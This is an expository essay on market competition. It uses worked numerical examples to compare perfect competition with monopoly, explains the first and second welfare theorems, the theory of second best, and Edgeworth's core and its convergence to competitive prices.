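# Competition among many optimizers and when it makes markets benign

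## Markets as optimizers and what counts as a good outcome

In a perfectly competitive market, every buyer and seller takes the price as fixed. Economists usually contrast this with monopoly, a market with a single seller, to find out when pursuing private gain serves other people and when it works against them.

Hahn's *General Equilibrium Theory* (1980) describes a decentralized economy as a large number of individuals who each choose whatever looks most advantageous, without aiming at the social good or following an overall plan. Yet the shops have bread. Kenneth Arrow, in *General Economic Equilibrium*, called the coherence among these separate decisions remarkable, since buyers can ordinarily count on finding a seller.

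### Smith's claim and its modern form

Economists still quote the answer Adam Smith gave in *Of Restraints Upon the Importation from Foreign Countries of Such Goods*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) where he argued against duties and bans on imports. He reasoned that an owner of capital puts it where its produce will be worth most. Because a nation's annual revenue is the value of everything it produces, an owner who raises the value of his own produce also raises the national total. He "intends only his own gain", and an "invisible hand" leads him "to promote an end which was no part of his intention".

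Smith hedged the claim. He wrote that self-interest "frequently" promotes the interest of society, and much of the chapter concerns a case where it does not. Merchants and manufacturers gain most from a monopoly of the home market, he wrote, and they oppose every law likely to bring them more rivals. To illustrate the waste, he noted that Scotland could grow very good grapes with hotbeds and heated walls, and make wine from them at about thirty times the cost of importing it. The manufacturer who lobbies for a ban on imports is as self-interested as the one who competes against them, so something besides the motive has to explain why only the second serves the public.

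The modern form of the claim is a theorem about perfect competition, which Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved independently. Karl-Göran Mäler said in *Award ceremony speech*, given when Debreu received the economics prize in 1983, that under certain conditions the price mechanism brings about an efficient use of resources, in accordance with what consumers want. Price-taking is one of the conditions. Mäler warned his audience not to take this as a recommendation of laissez-faire. The conditions are sufficient for efficiency, and how far an actual economy meets them is an empirical question.

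### Optimizers

An optimizer is anything whose behaviour steadily pushes some quantity up, whether or not it has a mind. A firm that raises its profit is one example. The essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and keeps doing so after a disturbance. A ball in a valley fits this definition because it rolls to the bottom from wherever somebody drops it. A tree also fits, as does a team of builders who replace a wall that a visitor knocked down overnight.

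A market fits the description of an optimizer at two levels. Each firm works to raise its own profit. The market as a whole has an equilibrium, and in the simple model of supply and demand it returns there after a shock. When the price is too high, unsold goods pile up and sellers lower their prices. When it is too low, buyers who can't get the goods offer more. According to CORE Econ's *Gains from trade in competitive equilibrium*, part of a free online textbook, the total gains from trade in a competitive market are greatest at equilibrium. So the market raises a quantity that none of its members is trying to raise, which is the effect Smith's invisible hand describes.

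A market with one seller also has an equilibrium, and returns to it just as dependably as a competitive market does. That equilibrium is worse, and measuring how much worse requires a few more definitions.

### Price-taking, market power and surplus

The marginal cost of a good is the cost of producing one more unit. Price-taking means treating the market price as fixed when deciding what to buy, sell or make. CORE Econ's *Supply, demand, and competitive equilibrium* lists the conditions under which people must be price-takers: many buyers and sellers who act independently, identical goods, prices that everybody knows, and traders who always seek the best price. A wheat farmer is close to being a price-taker because nobody will pay her more than the going rate, and she can sell her whole crop at that rate.

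Market power is the ability to gain by moving the price away from the competitive level. *The Economic Rationale for Antimonopoly Law and Policy* adds that a firm does not have market power if it can hold its price above marginal cost only briefly before losing too much business.

Surplus is the gain from trade, measured in money. If a buyer would pay 50 for something and gets it for 30, her consumer surplus is 20. If the unit cost 20 to make, the seller's producer surplus is 10, and the total is 30. A price of 45 would shift most of the gain to the seller and leave the total at 30. Georgiadis, in *Monopoly & Welfare Loss*, therefore gives a second formula for total surplus, consumers' total benefit minus the cost of production, which does not include the price. The price affects the total only by changing how many trades take place. Deadweight loss is surplus that nobody receives because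 worthwhile trades do not happen.

Producer surplus ignores fixed costs, such as the rent on a factory, so it equals profit only when there are none.

An outcome is Pareto efficient when nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (1983), on Debreu's prize, describes this as a situation without any waste. Such an outcome can still be very unequal. For example, it is Pareto efficient for one person to own everything if that person would be worse off losing any of it.

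### One market, two outcomes

Suppose the demand for a good is

price = 100 − quantity,

and every unit costs 20 to make, with no fixed costs. One way to picture the demand is as a queue of buyers who each want one unit, with the keenest at the front. The buyer in place 10 would pay 90, the buyer in place 60 would pay 40, and the buyer in place 80 would pay exactly what the unit costs. (The totals below treat quantity as continuous, so they are areas of triangles and rectangles.)

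Under perfect competition the price has to be 20. At any higher price a price-taking seller gains on every extra unit and wants to sell as many as possible, so more goods reach the market than buyers want and the price falls. At any lower price nobody supplies anything. Setting 20 = 100 − quantity gives a quantity of 80. Consumer surplus is the triangle between the demand line and the price, with a height of 100 − 20 = 80 and a base of 80:

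½ × 80 × 80 = 3,200.

Sellers receive only enough to cover their costs, which economists define to include an ordinary return on the owners' capital.

Now give the whole market to one firm, with the same cost and the same wish for profit. It has to charge everybody the same price. Its profit is the gap between price and cost, times the quantity:

(100 − quantity − 20) × quantity = 80 × quantity − quantity².

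The slope of this expression is 80 − 2 × quantity, which reaches zero at a quantity of 40. The price is then 100 − 40 = 60, and the profit is (60 − 20) × 40 = 1,600.

The monopolist stops at 40 units, even though the next buyer would pay 59 for something that costs 20, because selling to her would mean lowering the price to 59 for everyone. The firm would gain 39 on the new sale but lose 1 on each of the 40 units it was already selling, so its profit would fall to 1,599. A price-taker doesn't consider that loss because it treats the price as beyond its control. The two outcomes differ only because the monopolist takes account of its own effect on the price, not because it is greedier than the competitive firm.

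Consumer surplus under monopoly is the smaller triangle above the price of 60, ½ × 40 × 40 = 800. The deadweight loss comes from buyers 41 to 80, who would each pay at least 20 but go without. Their lost surplus is another triangle, ½ × (60 − 20) × 40 = 800. Consumers are 2,400 worse off than under competition. Of that, 1,600 goes to the firm and 800 goes to no one. Macmillan's *Monopoly, Oligopoly, and Public Policy* makes the general point that consumers lose more from monopoly than the monopolist gains.

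The monopolist here sells exactly half the competitive quantity, as any monopolist does when demand is a straight line and marginal cost is constant. In CORE Econ's *Gains from trade*, a car maker with a marginal cost of 14,400 dollars charges 27,200 and sells 32 cars, but would sell 64 if it charged its marginal cost. A curved demand line would change the fraction.

In *Mankiw 9th Edn Chapter 15*, a critique of a standard textbook's chapter on monopoly, Hill raises a more serious difficulty, the "second-best" problem. The comparison treats one market as if the rest of the economy were efficient. If it is not, moving this market closer to competition may not raise total surplus. A monopolist whose factory pollutes a river may do less damage by making 40 units than competing firms would by making 80.

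### Three meanings of "benign"

People who call a market outcome benign may mean that it is efficient, that it is good for consumers, or that it is fair. An outcome can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose, in a variation on the example, that the monopolist learns the most each buyer would pay and charges exactly that. The outcome is efficient, but buyers gain nothing from the trade. CORE Econ sets this case as an exercise.

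| | Competition | Monopoly, one price | Monopoly, a separate price for each buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 20 | 60 | from 100 down to 20 |
| Quantity | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Profit | 0 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Consumer surplus | 3,200 | 800 | 0 |
| Deadweight loss | 0 | 800 | 0 |

When the firm charges each buyer a separate price, it can sell to one more person without lowering the price for everyone else. It therefore serves all 80 buyers, and the deadweight loss disappears. The result is as efficient as perfect competition, but consumers get none of the surplus. They are worse off than under the ordinary monopoly, which left them 800.

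The ordinary monopoly is inefficient. If the firm could sell one extra unit to the 41st buyer for 50 without changing its other prices, it would gain 30, she would gain 9, and nobody would lose. Moving from monopoly to competition is not a Pareto improvement, though, because the firm's owners lose 1,600. Consumers gain 2,400, so they could compensate the owners and still be 800 ahead. An economist who prefers competition because total surplus is higher is relying on the possibility of this compensation, whether or not anyone pays it.

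Fairness is harder to judge, and surplus is of little help. CORE Econ points out that a given sum of money means different things to rich and poor buyers, so adding up their surpluses is a bad measure of how well consumers are doing. If the good is a medicine, someone who would pay 90 may be wealthy and slightly unwell, while someone who can offer only 15 may be poor and very ill. The competitive price of 20 shuts out the second person, but the table shows no deadweight loss from her exclusion because the medicine costs more than 15 to make. Whether the monopolist's 1,600 is unfair likewise depends on facts that the example leaves out, such as who owns the firm and how they came to own it.

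### Are many optimizers necessary, and are they enough?

The two outcomes differ in the number of sellers, which suggests that the number of optimizers determines whether a market's outcome is good. This would mean both that good outcomes need many optimizers and that many optimizers are enough to produce them. Either claim could be false while the other is true.

If "good" means only efficient, the monopolist who charges each buyer a separate price already counts against the first claim. Friedrich Hayek objected to the ideal of perfect competition itself. He wrote in 1946 that it leaves a seller no use for advertising, undercutting or improving the product, so the term really describes "the absence of all competitive activities". CORE Econ partly agrees with him, arguing that a firm with few rivals is more likely to pay for research because competitors will not copy the results and take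 away the benefit. The running example leaves this out because it holds the product and its cost fixed. If research cut the monopolist's cost per unit from 20 to 10, its most profitable price would fall only from 60 to 55, so consumers would recover a little of their loss but still pay far more than the old competitive price.

The world oil market is evidence against the second claim. Oil is much the same whoever sells it, and the market has many sellers, yet in the 1970s OPEC, a group of large producers, raised the price by restricting supply together rather than acting independently.

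The Fulton Fish Market in New York had about 35 dealers with stalls close together. They did not display prices, but customers could walk from one to the next and ask. The economist Kathryn Graddy recorded 3,357 sales of whiting by one dealer and found that Asian buyers paid on average about 7% less per pound than white buyers. Nothing else about the transactions seemed to explain the gap. Her records cover only that dealer, and the gap doesn't show how far either price was above cost. But the dealer charged two prices for the same fish, which a price-taker could not have done, despite having about 34 rivals within walking distance.

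## Why the first welfare theorem assumes price-taking

The fish dealer had about 34 rivals and still was not a price-taker. Under the first welfare theorem, which Arrow and Debreu proved, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. The theorem assumes that traders are price-takers but sets no condition on how many rivals they have. Its proof is only a few lines long, and one of them depends on price-taking.

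### The theorem and its proof

The simplest setting is an exchange economy, in which people trade goods they already own and nobody produces anything. Each person's budget is the value of what she owns at the going prices, so someone with 10 apples can spend 30 if apples sell for 3 each. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and a final distribution of goods that meet two conditions. First, each person, treating the prices as fixed, has chosen the bundle of goods she likes best among those she can afford. Second, the total amount of each good that people choose equals the amount available.

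The proof also assumes local non-satiation, which means that whatever bundle a person has, she would prefer some slightly different one. Border's *The welfare theorems and the core of an economy* attaches only this condition to the theorem.

Suppose someone proposes a new distribution of the same goods that makes Ann better off than in equilibrium and makes nobody worse off.

1. At the equilibrium prices, Ann's new bundle costs more than her budget. If she could have afforded it, she would have bought it.
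2. Everybody else's new bundle costs at least their whole budget. If Ben's cost less, he could have bought it, spent the remainder on something extra, and ended up better off than in equilibrium.
3. Added together, the new bundles therefore cost more than all the budgets combined, which is the value of everything in the economy.
4. But the new bundles consist of the same goods at the same prices, so they cannot cost more than that. The proposal is impossible.

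Let p be the prices, ω the goods that exist and x the total the proposal hands out. Steps 1 to 3 give p·x > p·ω, but step 4 gives p·x ≤ p·ω. The textbook chapter *Welfare* extends the argument to firms. A price-taking firm has already chosen its most profitable plan, so no other plan could raise the total value of goods enough to pay for the proposal.

### Where the proof fails for a price-setter

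Step 1 is the one that needs price-taking. "If she could have afforded it, she would have bought it" is true of a person who can trade as much as she likes at the going price, but it need not be true of anyone else.

Recasting the earlier monopoly as an exchange economy shows the failure in numbers. One owner holds 100 units of a good, each worth 20 to her if she keeps it. The buyers are the same as before, and she does best by selling 40 units at 60 each. The extra sale described earlier, one unit to the 41st buyer for 50, would benefit both her and the buyer.

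At the going price of 60, the owner gives up a unit worth 60 and receives 50, so her new bundle costs 10 less than her budget. She prefers this bundle and can apparently afford it, but she did not choose it because she could not sell a 41st unit while the price stayed at 60. She would have had to lower the price to 59 for everyone.

Step 1 still holds for the buyer. He gets something priced at 60 for 50, so his new bundle costs 10 more than his budget. This excess cancels out the owner's shortfall, so the new bundles together cost exactly what the economy's goods are worth, and the contradiction disappears. *Welfare* likewise explains that the proof does not carry over to monopoly because "some agents do not take p as given".

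The four steps of the proof work for any number of people, even two, provided that everyone takes prices as fixed. Descriptions of the theorem often suggest that it requires many people. Marginal Revolution's *The First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics* (2007), a blog post, includes "very large numbers of buyers and sellers" among the assumptions. Large numbers matter because they give people a reason to take prices as fixed.

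### Why anyone would take prices as given

In the lecture notes *General Equilibrium in a Pure Exchange Economy*, Autor models two people who trade food for shelter and assumes that neither holds anything back to get a better price. He concedes that the assumption is "a bit contrived" for two people but says it is realistic with many. He keeps the model to two because he would rather not add another 100 agents.

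Someone also has to set the price. Makowski and Ostroy (1992), in *General Equilibrium and Market Socialism*, quote Arrow's 1959 complaint that if every participant takes prices as given, nobody is left to set them. Textbooks fill the gap with an imaginary auctioneer, who calls out prices and adjusts them until supply equals demand.

In the 1930s the economist Oskar Lange proposed a version of socialism in which a planning board would act as the auctioneer. The board would announce prices, and the managers of state firms would have to treat them as fixed, even managers who could change them. Makowski and Ostroy point out that the outcome would be efficient despite the managers' monopoly power, as long as they obeyed. But the manager of the monopoly in the running example would make no profit by obeying and selling 80 units at 20, and would make 1,600 by disobeying.

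Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, asked how much a consumer can gain by not taking prices as given. They had consumers announce what they would buy and sell at each price, and found that an honest announcement is generally not a consumer's best move. As the number of consumers grows, however, the most that any one of them can gain by manipulating the price approaches zero. They proved this for economies that grow by adding copies of the existing consumers, and for other growing economies that approach a limit where a small change in the economy cannot make the equilibrium price jump.

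To see the effect of adding copies, suppose each buyer's demand is price = 100 − quantity, and each seller's costs rise as she makes more, so that her tenth unit costs 10 and her fiftieth costs 50. With equal numbers of buyers and sellers, the competitive price is 50. Each seller sells 50 units and earns a surplus of ½ × 50 × 50 = 1,250.

Now let one seller hold back w units while everyone else continues to take the price as given. If there are n sellers, the price rises by w/(2n − 1), because the n buyers each buy a little less and the n − 1 other sellers each make a little more. Her surplus changes by

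50w/(2n − 1) − w² × (½ + 1/(2n − 1)).

This is largest when w = 50/(2n + 1), where it equals 1,250/(4n² − 1).

| Number of sellers | Price after she holds back | Her gain | Gain as a share of 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7 | 417 | 33% |
| 2 | 53.3 | 83 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 50.1 | 3.1 | 0.25% |
| 100 | 50.001 | 0.03 | 0.0025% |

The gain shrinks roughly with the square of the number of sellers, because in a larger market she has less effect on the price and also holds back fewer units. It never reaches zero, but with 100 sellers, even a few minutes spent working out how much to hold back would probably be worth more to her than the gain.

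In *Price-Taking Behavior*, Johansen (1977) compared this argument with other justifications of price-taking and concluded that they complement one another. Francis Edgeworth's older approach starts from bargaining and leads to the core, the set of allocations that no group of traders could improve on by trading only among themselves.

The calculation assumes that every seller offers the same good. If each one sells something slightly different, having many sellers may not make them price-takers. One model in *Welfare* has infinitely many firms, each negligible in the economy as a whole but the only maker of its own variety. If a firm loses about 5% of its sales when it raises its price by 1%, it charges 25% more than its marginal cost. The wage is then 20% below what an hour of work produces, so people work less than is efficient.

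### When people receive what they add

Makowski and Ostroy think that the standard theory describes price-taking without explaining it. In their account, perfect competition is a rivalry so strong that nobody can influence the price. They show that in such an equilibrium each person receives exactly what she adds to the economy, the amount by which everyone's total gains would fall without her.

Suppose a seller would accept as little as 20 for a painting and a buyer would pay up to 50. Their trade creates a surplus of 30. It can't happen without both of them, so each adds the full 30. Their contributions come to 60, but they have only 30 to share. Whatever the price, at least one of them gets less than he or she adds, and so has a reason to bluff about what the painting is worth.

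Suppose a second seller has an identical painting and would also accept 20. If either seller left, the buyer could buy from the other, so each seller adds nothing. The buyer still adds 30. At a price of 20, everyone receives exactly what they add, and neither seller can charge more without losing the buyer to the other. These three people are enough for perfect competition in Makowski and Ostroy's sense, because each seller has a perfect substitute.

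If two traders simply agree to take prices as fixed, the result is efficient, as the theorem implies, but at least one of them would do better by breaking the agreement. Makowski and Ostroy also give the example of Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera. If his firm could make any number of cameras at a constant cost and treated the price as given, it would make no profit, even though there would be no Polaroid cameras without it.

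A person who receives all the surplus she creates also has a reason to choose whatever creates the most. Suppose an inventor can develop only one of two products. The first would create a surplus of 100, of which she could keep 40, and the second would create 70, of which she could keep 60. She will choose the second, which is worse for society. If she could keep the whole surplus from either one, she would choose the first.

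In *Appropriation and Efficiency* (1995), Makowski and Ostroy turned this into a revised first welfare theorem for an economy where people can set prices and open new markets. It has two main conditions. The first, which they call full appropriation, is that people's private rewards match their contributions to society. The second, noncomplementarity, rules out failures to coordinate on which goods to produce. An example of such a failure is that nobody builds hydrogen cars because there are no filling stations, or filling stations because there are no cars, even if society would gain from having both.

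The revised theorem explains more than the original, but its conditions are harder to meet. Economists have designed schemes that pay people the full value of their contributions even where some have monopoly power. These schemes usually need outside money, such as the missing 30 in the case of the single seller and single buyer.

### A monopolist who charges each buyer the maximum

The monopolist described earlier, who charged each buyer the most he would pay, was not a price-taker. The first welfare theorem therefore does not apply, but the outcome was still efficient, so price-taking is sufficient for efficiency but not necessary. Marginal Revolution warns against inferring that markets cannot be efficient because they do not meet the theorem's conditions.

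The firm's outcome is efficient because the firm receives all the surplus it adds, which Makowski and Ostroy call the familiar case of full appropriation. Its profit is the total surplus, so raising one raises the other. An ordinary monopolist has to leave some of the surplus to its buyers, and it gives up sales that would add to the total in order to reduce the amount it leaves.

The buyers, however, get none of what they add, which gives them a reason to deceive the firm. The buyer in place 10 would pay 90. If he could pass for the buyer in place 80, he would pay 20 and keep 70. The firm therefore has to learn what people would pay without relying on their word. It also has to prevent resale, or the buyer in place 80 could buy a unit for 20 and sell it to someone who would otherwise pay the firm 90.

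Even a firm with perfect information might lose some of the surplus in the long run. Suppose a buyer could spend 10 on a course that would raise the product's value to him from 50 to 75. The course would create a net gain of 15, but he would not take it because the firm would then raise his price to 75. At a uniform competitive price of 20, he would keep the extra 25 and enrol.

### The second welfare theorem

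A competitive equilibrium can be efficient and still very unequal. Under the conditions of the second welfare theorem, competitive markets can reach any Pareto efficient allocation if the government first redistributes wealth in the right way. It has to use lump-sum transfers, whose size does not depend on what anybody does. Autor concludes that there is no intrinsic trade-off between efficiency and equality.

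The theorem also weakens one possible defence of monopoly, that the owner ought to have the 1,600 she earns. Under competition, the buyers could pay her that amount in lump sums and still be better off than under monopoly, as the earlier comparison showed.

The second welfare theorem needs much stronger conditions than the first. People must prefer mixtures of goods to extremes, and production must not become cheaper per unit as it grows. The first theorem needs neither assumption, since it starts from an equilibrium that already exists. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, adds that after a government redistributes wealth, the economy may have several equilibria, and markets may settle on a worse one than the government intended. Transfers are also difficult in practice, because a government that wants to tax the rich usually has to base the tax on their income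 or property, and people can change both.

### Second best

Both theorems assume that every market is competitive. The second-best problem that Hill raised concerns an economy in which at least one market has to remain a monopoly. Lipsey and Lancaster, in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956, reprinted in 1973), showed that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for efficiency, meeting more of the others may make things worse.

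Suppose that tea and coffee both cost 10 a packet to make and both sell for 20, and that nothing can be done about the tea monopoly. A shopper who wants one packet would pay up to 28 for tea and 21 for coffee. She buys tea, which gives her a surplus of 8 and the tea firm a profit of 10, for a total surplus of 18. Then competition brings the price of coffee down to 10. Coffee would now give her a surplus of 11, so she switches. She is better off by 3, but the tea firm loses its profit of 10, and the total surplus falls from 18 to 11.

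Before the change, both prices were twice the cost, so she compared the two drinks as she would have if both had sold at cost. Afterwards, coffee was cheaper relative to tea than their costs warranted. But someone who dislikes tea and would pay 15 for coffee can now buy it, which creates a surplus of 5. With 100 shoppers of the first kind, competition in coffee lowers total surplus unless it attracts at least 140 of the second.

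Kaplow (2022), in *Competition Policy in a Simple General Equilibrium Model*, studies an economy with many industries, where prices exceed marginal cost nearly everywhere. He first holds the number of firms in the other industries fixed and finds that tougher competition policy tends to raise welfare when applied to an industry whose markup is high compared with the rest of the economy, and to lower it when the industry's markup is comparatively low. Spending shifts to the newly competitive industry from the others, so the harm in those industries can be as large as the benefit.

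The result may change again when firms can enter and leave freely. Industries that lose customers also lose profits, so some of their firms close, which saves the cost of running them. This saving offsets the harm if those firms all made the same product. But if customers valued the variety, losing it harms them further, and the original harm may remain in full.

How much the theory of second best matters in practice depends on how strongly markets affect one another. Some critics argued that economists can safely ignore it where two parts of the economy do not interact. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, accepts the logic but knows of few, if any, demonstrated cases of such separation. He also argues that price-setting firms vastly outnumber price-takers, so a policy that would be right if there were only one distortion is a poor guide.

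Lipsey thinks governments should look for improvements case by case, using evidence about the particular market and a good deal of judgment, rather than give up on competition. In the example, before opening the coffee market, a government would find out how many tea drinkers would switch and check whether it really can do nothing about the tea monopoly. If the price of tea also fell to 10, the first shopper would go back to tea and the surplus of 18 would return, with all of it now going to her.

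## How bargaining among many traders converges on competitive prices

The first welfare theorem takes prices as given, and textbooks have to invent an auctioneer to explain where they came from. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth assumed no prices and asked what happens if people bargain directly and can abandon any deal for a better one.

### Edgeworth's question

Edgeworth called a contract a settlement if the people involved could not all agree to change it. The settlement was final if it also could not be changed by "recontract", in which some of the people drop the deal without the others' consent and make a new one. For example, an auctioneer recontracts when she drops the last bidder for a higher one.

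In Edgeworth's simplest example, Robinson Crusoe hires Friday, and they have to agree on a wage and an amount of work. Many combinations are settlements, because any change would make one of the two men worse off. Some settlements favour Crusoe and others favour Friday, and nothing in the situation determines which one they reach. Edgeworth concluded that the outcome is indeterminate without competition and fully determinate under perfect competition. Between those extremes, the more competition there is, the less indeterminate the outcome.

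Edgeworth's final settlements are the allocations in the core, which are those that no coalition of traders can block. A coalition blocks an allocation if all its members could do better using only what they own between them.

A coalition can be a single person, who would block any deal that is worse for her than not trading. It can also be everybody, so under ordinary assumptions about preferences every core allocation is Pareto efficient, as Boyd (2022) shows in *The Edgeworth Conjecture*. Crusoe and Friday can reach an efficient deal without competition. If bargaining is free, efficiency does not depend on the number of traders, and adding traders only narrows the range of possible terms.

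### Why competitive equilibria are in the core

*Core of a replica economy* (Border, 2006) proves that every competitive equilibrium lies in the core. The proof applies the argument for the first welfare theorem to a coalition instead of the whole economy. If a coalition could block the equilibrium, its members' new bundles would together cost more at the equilibrium prices than everything they own, which is impossible because the bundles consist of exactly those goods.

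Not every deal in the core matches a competitive equilibrium. Crusoe and Friday have many deals in their core, and usually only one or a few of them do.

### An example with two goods

Suppose r traders of type A each own one unit of good x, and r traders of type B each own one unit of good y. A trader's utility, a measure of how well off she is, equals √(xy), so a trader with only one of the goods has a utility of zero.

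An efficient outcome gives every trader equal amounts of x and y. If each A trader ends up with t units of each good, each B trader ends up with 1 − t, and their utilities are also t and 1 − t. In a competitive equilibrium the two goods have the same price, so everyone swaps half a unit and t = 0.5.

With one trader of each type, every t from 0 to 1 is in the core, because both get zero if they fail to agree.

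With two of each type, suppose somebody proposes t = 0.4. The two A traders can leave with one of the B traders, taking two units of x and one of y, which leaves the other B trader with nobody to trade with. They can then divide the goods so that all three gain. Giving the B trader 0.86 of x and 0.43 of y raises her utility from 0.6 to 0.608, and giving each A trader 0.57 of x and 0.285 of y raises each one's utility from 0.4 to 0.403.

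In general, a coalition of a A traders and b B traders can divide a total utility of √(ab) among its members however it likes. It can block the proposal if

√(ab) > a × t + b × (1 − t).

When a is larger than b, this simplifies to t < 1/(1 + √(a/b)). The closer a/b is to 1, the higher this limit. The coalition that protects the A traders best is therefore the one closest to balance without being exactly balanced, which is all r of them with r − 1 of the B traders. The lowest share that an A trader can be held to is

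√(r − 1) / (√r + √(r − 1)).

By symmetry, a coalition of r B traders and r − 1 A traders sets the highest value of t. An A trader gives up 1 − t of x for t of y, so the price of x in units of y is t/(1 − t).

| Traders of each type | Coalition that sets the lower limit | Core shares for A | Price of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 A alone | 0 to 1 | any |
| 2 | 2 A and 1 B | 0.414 to 0.586 | 0.71 to 1.41 |
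| 3 | 3 A and 2 B | 0.450 to 0.550 | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| 10 | 10 A and 9 B | 0.487 to 0.513 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| 100 | 100 A and 99 B | 0.499 to 0.501 | 0.995 to 1.005 |

With ten traders of each type, the terms of every core deal in this example are within about 5% of the competitive price, even though no trader takes a price as given.

The core starts out smaller when traders can do reasonably well without trading. Boyd gives each trader two units of one good and one unit of the other. With one trader of each type, the core shares range only from 0.471 to 0.529, and adding a second trader of each type narrows them to between 0.491 and 0.509.

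### The limit theorem

Edgeworth worked with two goods and two types of trader. In 1963 Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved a version of his result for any number of goods and any fixed number of types. They enlarged the economy by adding equal numbers of every type. They assumed that preferences are continuous, that people want more of each good, and that anyone who likes two different bundles equally prefers a mixture of them to either one. They showed that an allocation that stays in the core however many traders are added this way must be a competitive equilibrium.

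The proof first shows that traders of the same type receive the same bundle. If they did not, the worst-off trader of each type could leave and form a coalition. Their goods would be just enough to give each of them the average bundle for her type. Members whose type had been treated unequally would prefer this to what they had, and they could share a little of their gain with the other members.

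Next, consider all the trades that would make a trader of some type better off than the proposed allocation. Suppose a mixture of these trades cancels out, so that whatever some people give up, others receive. For example, it might need 52% A traders and 48% B traders. A coalition with those proportions could block the proposal by carrying out the trades among its members. If the proportions are not exact fractions, close approximations will do, and an economy with enough copies of each trader has enough people to form such a coalition.

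If an allocation survives at every size, therefore, no mixture of improving trades cancels out. By a standard theorem in geometry, a flat surface then separates the improving trades from the point where nobody trades. The tilt of that surface gives a price for each good, which is how Debreu and Scarf derived prices from bargaining. At these prices, every improving trade costs at least as much as it brings in, and strictly more if traders start with some of every good. Nobody can then afford anything better, so the allocation is a competitive equilibrium.

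In the example, no group can block a share of 0.49 when there are 13 traders of each type. With 14 of each, a group of 14 A traders and 13 B traders can block it, and that group can still do so if thousands more people join the market.

### Beyond exact copies

Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, objected that the Debreu–Scarf model needs far more traders of each type than there are types, whereas real people differ in what they own and want. He also thought it inconsistent to assume that individual traders have no influence when their number is finite, because each then has a little influence.

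Aumann modeled a market with as many traders as there are points on a line. Removing one point, or even a billion, does not change the line's length, so a coalition matters only if it takes up some of that length. In this economy, the core and the set of competitive equilibria are identical. Aumann pointed out that this is not true for any finite number of traders. The result allows traders to have different goods and preferences, and does not require them to prefer mixtures. Aumann compared the model to treating a fluid as continuous although it consists of molecules.

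The continuum contains coalitions in every proportion, and the limit theorem also holds because of this variety of coalitions. Lopes and Turchick (2026), in *Core equivalence in coalition production economies*, get a similar result for small economies where people produce goods together, if a person can put a fraction of her productive capacity into a coalition. If the traders in the example could split their participation this way, 0.5 would be the only share in the core even with just one A trader and one B trader.

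When the number of traders is finite, it matters how quickly the core shrinks as traders are added. In *The rate of convergence of the core of an economy* (1975, published online in 2013), Debreu proved that if preferences are smooth enough, the core's size is usually proportional to one over the number of traders. In the example, the lowest share is about 1/(8r) below 0.5. Lloyd Shapley constructed exceptions whose cores shrink arbitrarily slowly, but Debreu showed that these require starting endowments that would have zero probability of being chosen at random.

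Robert Anderson's *An elementary core equivalence theorem* (1978) gives a bound for any finite exchange economy in which people want more, without requiring copies or a preference for mixtures. For each core allocation there are prices, scaled to add up to 1, at which two gaps are small. One is the gap between the value of what a trader receives and the value of what she brought. The other is the gap between her budget and the least she would have to spend to get something better. Added up over all traders, neither gap can exceed

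2 × number of goods × largest amount of any good that one trader brings.

If there are two goods and each trader brings at most one unit, the total is at most 4. With 1,000 traders, the average is at most 0.004 per person. But if one trader brings 500 units, the bound on the average rises to 2, which is too large to be informative.

### When one trader stays large

Aumann did not expect his theorem to apply to a market with a participant as large as General Motors. To see why, suppose that a single A trader owns ten units of x and faces ten B traders with one unit of y each. Let t be her share of the total supply of both goods, and consider only outcomes that treat the B traders alike. The core ran from t = 0.487 to 0.513 with ten separate A traders, but now it runs from 0.487 to 1.

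The upper limit disappears because the B traders used to block a high t by leaving with nine of the ten A traders, which is impossible when there is only one A trader. Adding more B traders, and giving the A trader more x to match, raises the lower limit towards 0.5 but leaves the upper limit at 1.

Under the core's assumption that people carry out every worthwhile trade, the outcome is efficient even at t = 1, and market power changes only who gets the gains. Boyd compares such extreme allocations to the outcome under a monopolist who charges each buyer the most that buyer will pay.

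Now split the ten units between two A traders who own five each. If they receive equal shares, the upper limit falls from 1 to 0.523, because either of them could leave with six B traders. Benyamin Shitovitz proved a general version in 1973, and HET Website's *Atoms Revisited*, part of an online history of economic thought, sets out the conditions:

- There are at least two large traders, and the rest of the market is a continuum of small ones.
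- The large traders have the same preferences and own goods in the same proportions, although one may be much bigger than another.
- Their preferences are convex, meaning roughly that they do not prefer extremes to mixtures.

The core then contains only competitive equilibria. Jean Gabszewicz and Jean-François Mertens found that this result can still hold with one large trader if enough small traders resemble her.

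Shitovitz illustrated his theorem with a hundred-room hotel and a three-room hotel whose rooms are of the same quality. Say the large hotel charges 100 and the small one 50. The small hotel could drop its three guests and offer their rooms for 70 to three guests of the large hotel. The small hotel and its new guests would all gain, so this coalition blocks the original arrangement. By this reasoning, the large hotel has to charge the competitive price to keep all its guests.

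But the large hotel could take in the three people whom the small hotel dropped, and go on charging 100. The definition of the core leaves out this response. HET Website calls this feature of the theory "rather ridiculous", and the omission is a good reason to doubt that a hotel with three rooms would force one with a hundred to lower its price.

Aumann (1973) described markets where a monopolist does worse in the core than she would under perfect competition. Turchet (2022), in *Advantageous Monopolies in General Equilibrium*, calls this counterintuitive and uses a different model, in which the monopolist decides how much to sell and the small traders then buy at whatever price clears the market. Under mild assumptions, whenever the outcome differs from perfect competition, the monopolist gains and the small traders lose.

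If the large A trader can choose how much x to sell, she gains by selling very little. The B traders spend half of their y on x whatever the price, so she receives five units of y however little x she sells. If she sells almost none, her utility is nearly √(10 × 5) ≈ 7.1, compared with 5 under competition. She has no best choice, because she could always do better by selling even less. Turchet avoids this problem by assuming that buyers respond more strongly to price. The B traders keep the other five units of y but have almost no x, a waste that could not occur in the core.

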